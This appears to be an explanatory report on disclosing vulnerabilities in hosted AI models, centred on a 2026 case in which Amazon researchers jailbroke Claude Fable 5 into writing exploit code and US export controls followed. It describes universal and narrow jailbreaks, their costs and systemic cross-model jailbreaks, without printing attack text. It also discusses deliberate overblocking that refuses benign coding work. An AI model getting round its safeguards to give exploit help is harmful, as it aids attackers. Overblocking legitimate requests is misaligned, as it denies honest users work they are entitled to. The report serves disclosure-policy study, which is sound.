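# Who should receive vulnerability reports about hosted AI models: developers, hosts or governments

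## What is a vulnerability in a hosted AI model, and who is involved?

Businesses often buy access to an AI model from a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, instead of from the company that built it. The provider runs the model on its own computers, tests it and watches for customers who abuse it. When a provider finds a way around a model's protections, or catches someone using the model to do harm, it has to decide whom to tell. This question drew wide attention in June 2026, when a report by Amazon researchers about Claude Fable 5, a model built by the AI company Anthropic, reached the US government, which responded with export controls.

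### The developer, the host and the government

Suppose an insurance company buys access to one of Anthropic's Claude models to draft replies to claims. It does so through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models. Anthropic is the developer, which trained the model and designed its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. AWS is the host, which runs the model, maintains the machines and bills the insurer.

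When a clerk submits a claim, the text goes to AWS, which sends back the reply. AWS's *Data protection* describes the standard arrangement: the developer delivers its software, and AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic therefore sees neither the insurer's prompts nor Claude's replies. In June 2026, however, AWS documented a setting that allows Bedrock to share customers' data with developers, and required it for access to certain models. The terms for Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 were different in November 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some large customers. AWS may have people review whatever automated checks flag, but it does not pass the stored material to the developer.

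Government has no part in the insurer's purchase, but public bodies test some models before release, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A government can also order a developer to restrict a model, which no cloud provider can do.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers use several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They also search past use for signs of abuse and can ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe broadly the same safeguards.

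An answer may look harmless until one reads the question that prompted it, so the paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that evaluate an answer together with the conversation around it. To save computing time, a simpler check runs first, and a more intensive one runs only on the exchanges that the first check flags.

Cases are hardest when attackers and defenders do the same work. For example, an engineer and a criminal may both search a company's code for security holes, one to repair them and the other to break in. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole), low-risk dual use such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign work such as debugging. It aims to block everything in the first two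 classes. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks only obtain help that is probably harmless but that the safeguards block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and developers worry about this kind most.

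Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how wide a range of requests it must work on. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as a jailbreak that works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain. A technique that worked on nearly all cyberattack requests but no biology requests would meet FAR.AI's definition but arguably not CNAS's. A claim that a model has "no universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

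No known method prevents all jailbreaks, and Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible". CNAS attributes the problem to machine learning in general. A safeguard trained this way has to infer from a finite set of examples which requests are acceptable and which are dangerous. Better examples make it more accurate but not perfect, so attackers can still find dangerous requests that it accepts.

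A mathematical argument points the same way. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no filter running in a feasible amount of time can tell from harmless ones. They also identified a natural setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally infeasible. These results rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they do not show how hard any particular commercial model is to break.

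Testing suggests that some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. Of two models released six months apart, however, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse as the other. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

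FAR.AI's comparison of July 2026 put prices on the differences. Its testers ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 the answer was $58 for a jailbreak covering every domain tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell for under $300. Against Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the testers found nothing, and put the likely cost above $14,000. FAR.AI warned that this was no certificate of safety, and the warning was apt. Within a week Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper has himself reported jailbreaks to developers.)

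OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Developers can make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, but they should expect to keep receiving reports of new ones.

### Three kinds of finding

"Vulnerability" can refer to quite different discoveries, and the choice of recipient depends on which of them a host has made.

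A host such as AWS may find a flaw in its own software. Suppose a fault in Bedrock, its service for running AI models, let one customer read another's prompts. AWS built the service and can repair it, and the fault doesn't involve the developer's model. Ordinary security practice covers such cases well. The boundary between host and developer is a little blurred, though, because AWS also runs a copy of the developer's own software. Presumably the developer would have to fix a bug in that code and AWS would have to install the fix.

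A jailbreak, by contrast, exploits a weakness in the model and the safeguards its developer designed, so it may well affect people who have never dealt with the host that found it. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A jailbreak that an Amazon researcher discovers on Bedrock could work for a customer of any of these sellers.

The host may instead have a misuse finding, which is evidence that a particular customer or attacker is using a model to do harm. AWS automatically checks for breaches of its own rules and the developers' rules. When it suspects a breach, it can ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks,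 and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks and misuse findings often overlap, since the records of an attack may contain the technique that made it possible. But a researcher can demonstrate a jailbreak without harming anyone, and a criminal can do harm with requests the safeguards were never meant to block. A developer responds to a jailbreak by changing its safeguards, whereas a host can respond to misuse by cutting off the customer. A misuse report also includes information about an identifiable customer, which a description of a jailbreak doesn't have to include.

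The dispute over reporting is mainly about jailbreaks and misuse findings. A host both finds and fixes flaws in its own software. But the developer, a different company, has to fix a jailbreak, and it may not see evidence of misuse unless the host shares it.

### Coordinated disclosure, and where jailbreaks differ

Software companies and security researchers handle flaws through an established procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that can repair it, or to a coordinator who passes the report on. The parties agree on an embargo, traditionally a few months, and keep the flaw confidential while the company prepares a fix. After the company releases the fix, the researcher or coordinator publishes an advisory. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated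 disclosures since 1988, often among many affected companies at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the procedure as a hard-won compromise between researchers and companies. It gives the company time to act and prevents it from keeping the finding secret permanently.

Jailbreaks fit this procedure imperfectly, first because they are harder to fix. A programmer can often find the faulty lines in ordinary software and replace them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an early brief that a machine-learning model's weaknesses are harder to pin down, because data shape the model more than a programmer's logic does. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the company expects people to find other techniques. Google has argued that such repairs take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts",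 and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They seem to be right about many known techniques, but blocking a class is still not a final fix. An embargo that ends "when the flaw is fixed" may therefore have no clear end, and the parties would need to agree on a date or a measured rate of blocking.

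The same technique may also work on rival models. A software flaw can affect many products when they share a component, but the companies affected by a jailbreak may have no code in common. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven affected by another. Each jailbreak worked with almost identical wording on all the services it affected. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, so X had 17 days' notice while most others had 50. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than "single-vendor bugs". But a technique that works on one model may fail on another. FAR.AI's attacks produced hundreds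 of jailbreaks for the two weakest models it tested and none for the two strongest, so someone has to test a technique on each model to learn who needs to be notified.

A stricter classifier also blocks some honest users' requests, whereas a good software patch fixes the flaw without making the product worse for them. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it trained after the Amazon report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI likewise warned that Astra's checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A developer may therefore have a good reason to leave a minor jailbreak unfixed, but outsiders will find it hard to tell this from neglect.

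Finally, people disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw at all. The CVE programme, which security professionals use to number software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. When a model explains how to attack somebody else's computer, the model itself is not harmed in any of these ways. DeepSeek argued similarly in its reply to CERT/CC, accepting that it faced a traditional jailbreak but denying that this was an "architectural-level vulnerability". Anthropic described the behaviour in the Amazon report as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company had also rejected an outside hacker's earlier claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Such disputes are partly about severity, for which the industry has no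 agreed scale, but they also arise because developers block some requests that they consider harmless. Getting a model to answer one of those requests defeats a safeguard but may not help an attacker.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run.

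### The possible routes for a report

Suppose an AWS researcher finds a jailbreak in the model the insurance company uses. The researcher could send the report by one of five routes. A report of misuse could follow the same routes, but it would include a customer's records.

- Developer only. AWS tells Anthropic and nobody else, even after a fix. Some existing programmes impose this on outside researchers: Anthropic's scheme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose even resolved findings without its consent.
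- Developer first. AWS tells Anthropic, allows an agreed period for a fix, and then informs other companies, the government or the public. This is closest to coordinated disclosure as software companies practise it.
- All at once. Anthropic, the other hosts, the developers of any other affected models and the relevant government agencies receive the report together, under a common embargo.
- Government first. AWS goes to an agency such as CAISI, which checks the claim and decides who else should hear of it and when. The agency might bring in the developer within hours, or might wait until it had finished its own assessment.
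- An independent body. AWS submits the report to a clearinghouse, an organisation that takes in reports, checks them and passes them to everyone affected. CERT/CC played much of this part for the two jailbreaks of 2025. The clearinghouse would still need a rule on whether developers and governments hear at the same moment or one after the other.

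## What happened when Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

The Fable 5 case doesn't fully match any of these five routes. Amazon appears to have told both Anthropic and the US government within two days of the model's release. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone a day after the government heard. Much of the public record of those days comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts conflict on several points.

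### From release to withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use such models to find and repair holes in their own software. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stricter safeguards. High-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*.

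The US government knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government and the UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A source whom Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes as close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times and that the government did not object.

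Amazon's researchers tested the new model, Fable 5, and found a way past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later argued that weaker models could do the same.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding. The fullest account is *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article based on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune that Jassy brought up the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks might threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the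 same day, and also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

By Friday morning, top White House officials were involved. Bessent met Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and other officials. They then contacted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, according to Cai and Haslett's (2026) Politico story, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. The officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. Amodei replied that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. This did not persuade the officials. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and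 that the administration felt it had "proof".

President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models, and it had taken them offline by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days.

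### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, the term broadly covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and companies incorporated elsewhere. Lutnick did not order Anthropic to withdraw anything.

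When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, US law can treat the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore applied to a customer in Paris and to a French engineer working at Anthropic's offices.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not reliably block only foreign persons. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the company disabled both models for all its customers. Customers of AWS and the other hosts lost Fable 5 too. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that their company had "snitched", while others were sorry they never got to use the model.

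Officials could act this quickly because they used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can send this letter privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

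It is doubtful that the law allowed the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received any technology, since the user never sees the model's parameters or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with enough access could copy some of Fable 5's abilities without holding the model, by training a new model on its answers (distillation). But the rules on deemed exports exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the mere possibility of copying seems a weak basis for control.

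Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted foreigners from every country. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation complained that this barred even Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from research, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, calls the order a significant new application of export control powers to advanced AI. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the controls were no longer in effect a week later.

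### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards. This makes some sense because officials could vet each organisation on a list, whereas anyone could buy Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how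 Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

On June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning that the models could reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Anthropic promised to restore it on the three cloud platforms as quickly as possible, so their customers may have waited longer.

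### Where the accounts conflict

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, and they place this before Jassy's call, but they give no day or hour. Anthropic has not published a date. It wrote on June 12 that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, so it had the report by that evening at the latest. It also wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which suggests that the report came from Amazon or another company. This does not prove that Anthropic heard first, but no one involved has publicly denied it.

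Accounts of how the government learned of the finding are harder to reconcile. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. Fortune reported that Jassy raised the finding unprompted on a call about another subject. These accounts could both be partly true if the "request" was the officials' suggestion that he speak to Bessent. Or officials may have asked Amazon to assess Fable 5 from the start. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether they had prompted the tests. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The difference matters for any rule on reporting, because a host that answers a government's question is in a different position from one that volunteers a finding about another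 company's product.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and three people familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett much the same. None of these accounts names the companies or describes what they said. The companies may have reported jailbreaks of their own, repeated Amazon's finding or expressed a general worry about the model. Anthropic believed on June 12 that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If that is right, the other companies added pressure but little or no new technical evidence.

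Accounts also differ on when the 90-minute deadline began. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. That deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, the 90 minutes began with the letter. The earlier time is more likely, because Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls, and The Decoder was summarising other outlets' reporting, including Axios's.

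Officials remember those hours differently. One told Cai and Haslett that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was "never any begging — or asking", only the deadline. An official also told Axios that the talks took place over several hours early on Friday, but the person close to Anthropic said the government first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Officials said they had been told that he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". Both accounts of the talks could be partly right, since the times are consistent with the government setting a deadline at about 1 p.m., letting it pass and continuing to press Anthropic until the letter went out.

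The most important of these disputes is whether Anthropic refused to act, because the administration's justification depends on it. David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he refused. Sacks presented this as his belief, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. A source familiar with the administration's thinking, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us*, described Anthropic's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to the company told the same reporters that Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue. The senior White House official who spoke to Cai and Haslett gave a milder account than Sacks, saying that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model.

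That last account deserves some weight because it comes from the side with an interest in saying Amodei refused. It suggests that he declined to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon but did not reject a repair. A company can switch off a model in minutes, but it is unlikely to train, test and install a new classifier in an hour and a half. If the deadline was real, the demand to fix or withdraw the model was in effect a demand to withdraw it.

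### The case for the order and the case against

The administration's argument began with Anthropic's own warnings. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release in April because of what it could do in the wrong hands, and officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Fable 5 differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, and a partner both sides trusted had now shown a way around them. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Sacks's view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to regard as less than serious. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

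Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. One person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Officials claimed that the company had failed to "honor" a June 2 executive order that asked developers to share advanced models with the government before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the agencies had not yet built the review process the order called for. But officials who had just asked for cooperation might reasonably have expected a developer to pause when they raised an alarm.

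In response to the charge that the administration had singled out one company, an official told Axios that other models did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. Sacks said he wanted Fable 5 fixed and back on sale as soon as possible.

Anthropic replied that the government had misunderstood the finding. In its June 12 statement, it said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. When it launched Fable 5, it had said that narrow jailbreaks would occur. It planned to make universal ones very difficult to find and to monitor for attacks, which was why it had begun requiring 30-day retention of customer data. It said no one had sent it a jailbreak that had led to harm. The company argued that if a finding of this kind justified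 recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release a new model.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no specific details of the concern. This complaint is valid even if the officials were right about the danger, because a developer can't repair a flaw that nobody will describe to it. It is weaker to the extent that Anthropic already had Amazon's report and could guess what the officials meant, as its statement indicates.

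Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Her view may be correct, but Anthropic chose her to review the report. Officials relied on the NSA's assessment, which has not been published.

### Earlier quarrels with the government

The administration already distrusted Anthropic when it received Amazon's report. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the negotiations failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and on March 3 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which the government had never done to a US business. Anthropic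 challenged the label in court. Sacks and a White House official both said this dispute had nothing to do with the export controls.

The dispute over access to Mythos bears more directly on the order. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would receive the model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news accounts named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

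According to the White House, this was when the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls, a couple of weeks before the Amazon report. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked access without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This matters when interpreting the NSA's check of Amazon's findings, because the agency already favoured the measure that officials took after consulting it.

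In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that officials issued the order partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Nolan wrote that the group had used the same jailbreak that Amazon found, but Albergotti did not report that. The government would have had a much stronger reason to hurry if attackers had been using the technique, but no public evidence shows that they had.

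The terms of the order fit a concern about foreign access at least as well as a concern about the jailbreak. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners, and he cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Kessler told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. But Sacks and other officials said at the time that a prompt repair would have prevented the order, and they acted within about a day of Jassy's call. Amazon's report most likely triggered a measure that parts of the government already wanted. A similar report about a company on better terms with the White House might have led to a few phone calls and a repair.

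### Two days at most

Amazon's researchers were testing a newly released model, so they can hardly have reported the jailbreak to Anthropic before the launch on June 9. Jassy spoke to officials on June 11. Even if Amazon wrote to Anthropic within hours of the launch, Anthropic had about two days before the government knew and about three before the order. By comparison, even the last company CERT/CC notified in 2025 had 17 days before publication.

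The case is therefore a poor test of reporting to the developer first. No disclosure period could have run, and there is no public sign that Amazon and Anthropic had agreed on one. The events don't show whether Anthropic, if left alone, would have repaired the flaw within a month or kept treating it as too minor to fix. Anthropic produced a new classifier in less than three weeks, but by then its most important product was off the market.

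The case is also not a fair test of telling the government first, because officials had no settled procedure for checking such a report, bringing in the developer or deciding how long to wait. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Even a firm 30-day confidentiality agreement between Amazon and Anthropic would not have bound the government once Jassy had mentioned the finding on a call.

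## Which party can act on a report?

By the evening of June 12, Amazon, Anthropic and the US government all knew about the jailbreak, but only Anthropic could repair Fable 5. Amazon could suspend customers who used the technique on Bedrock, and the government could restrict the model everywhere, which it did. A company is unlikely to discover misuse if it can't see customers' prompts. Which company can see them varies between cloud platforms, and it changed for the most capable models during 2026.

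### What the developer can repair

A developer can retrain its safety classifiers or the model itself, limit access, or search past use for other people who tried the reported technique. After the Amazon report, Anthropic worked with the government to train the classifier that now stops the reported technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic says Fable 5 may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

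CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their view of the earlier safeguards is surprising because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model after Amazon got past those safeguards. Perhaps CAISI, like Anthropic, thought the bypass was minor.

Fable 5 was off sale for nearly three weeks, but part of that time was spent negotiating with officials, so the training itself may have taken less time. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. In an emergency, it can switch a model off, which took less than five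 hours on June 12.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge how much it hinders honest programmers. Safeguards also take specialists' time. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. A developer that receives many reports therefore has to choose which flaws to fix first.

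### What the host can do on its own service

A host can't retrain another company's model, but it controls the customer accounts. It can suspend a customer it suspects of misuse without waiting for the developer. It can also limit who may use a model from the start. AWS, for example, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations on an initial allow-list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

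A host could also add its own filters. AWS said in April 2026 that it may run classifiers on the use of other developers' models as well as its own. It described using them to detect patterns of abuse, and mentioned blocking requests only for child sexual abuse material. Blocking a newly reported jailbreak would be a somewhat different use, but AWS seems able to do it. Such a filter would protect only Bedrock, so an attacker could still try the same technique through another seller.

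The host may also be able to search its records for earlier uses of a reported jailbreak. AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, so it could check whether anyone had used the technique before the researcher found it. But AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses, so it could not run this search for that model.

Because of the 30-day limit, a host that is told late may have already deleted the evidence. Suppose an outside researcher reports a jailbreak to Anthropic on March 1, and Anthropic tells AWS on April 10. By then AWS has deleted its records from before about March 11. If criminals used the technique in February, AWS can no longer find them by searching its logs. During an embargo of several months, a host that doesn't know the technique will keep deleting records of its use.

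### Who can see the prompts and answers

Some misuse shows up only when a company compares many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, in which a single request may look like ordinary programming. To detect such a campaign, someone has to store the exchanges and look at them together, so Anthropic requires 30 days' storage for its "Covered Models", the Fable and Mythos models.

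Before Fable 5, AWS did not store prompts and answers on Bedrock, and nobody there read them. It could give developers anonymised statistics from its classifiers, but a developer could hardly use those to investigate a suspicious customer.

AWS at first required customers using Claude Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic, which wanted people to be able to review it. AWS warned customers that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Bedrock offered no other setting for the model.

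By the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, AWS had introduced a new setting under which Amazon's own staff may review the exchanges, IT Brief Australia reported. AWS still accepts the June setting, which it calls "legacy", but using it no longer sends anything to Anthropic. AWS says only that it does not share content with developers "today", so it is unclear how much Anthropic received over the summer. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS carries it out on Bedrock.

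Google has a similar system for models it designates "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Google Cloud stores every prompt and answer from these models for up to 30 days. Google and the developers run automated tools, including safety classifiers, on the stored material. Google's employees may then read flagged prompts, question the customer and suspend the account. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires customers to accept this storage and review before using the models.

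It is less clear whether Anthropic also receives the data from Google. Google tells customers that they must share it with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's instruction doesn't mention the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so it may be left over from the June launch. The contract would allow sharing in any case. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* of June 2026 said that Anthropic had no access to customers' content on Bedrock or Google's service, but Anthropic has since added an exception for Covered Models.

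Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the company runs some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Microsoft's Azure computers and reviews whatever its safety systems flag. Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data. Microsoft had previously told customers that it hosted every model on its own servers, with "no runtime connections to the model providers". It still runs OpenAI's models on Foundry, and its own systems and staff check prompts and answers for abuse.

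| Model and service | Who runs the model | Who examines flagged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud (managed by Google) | Google | Google staff; the companies' accounts conflict on whether Anthropic also receives data |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's leading models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's automated systems |
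| OpenAI's leading models on Google Cloud | Google | Google staff |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft staff |

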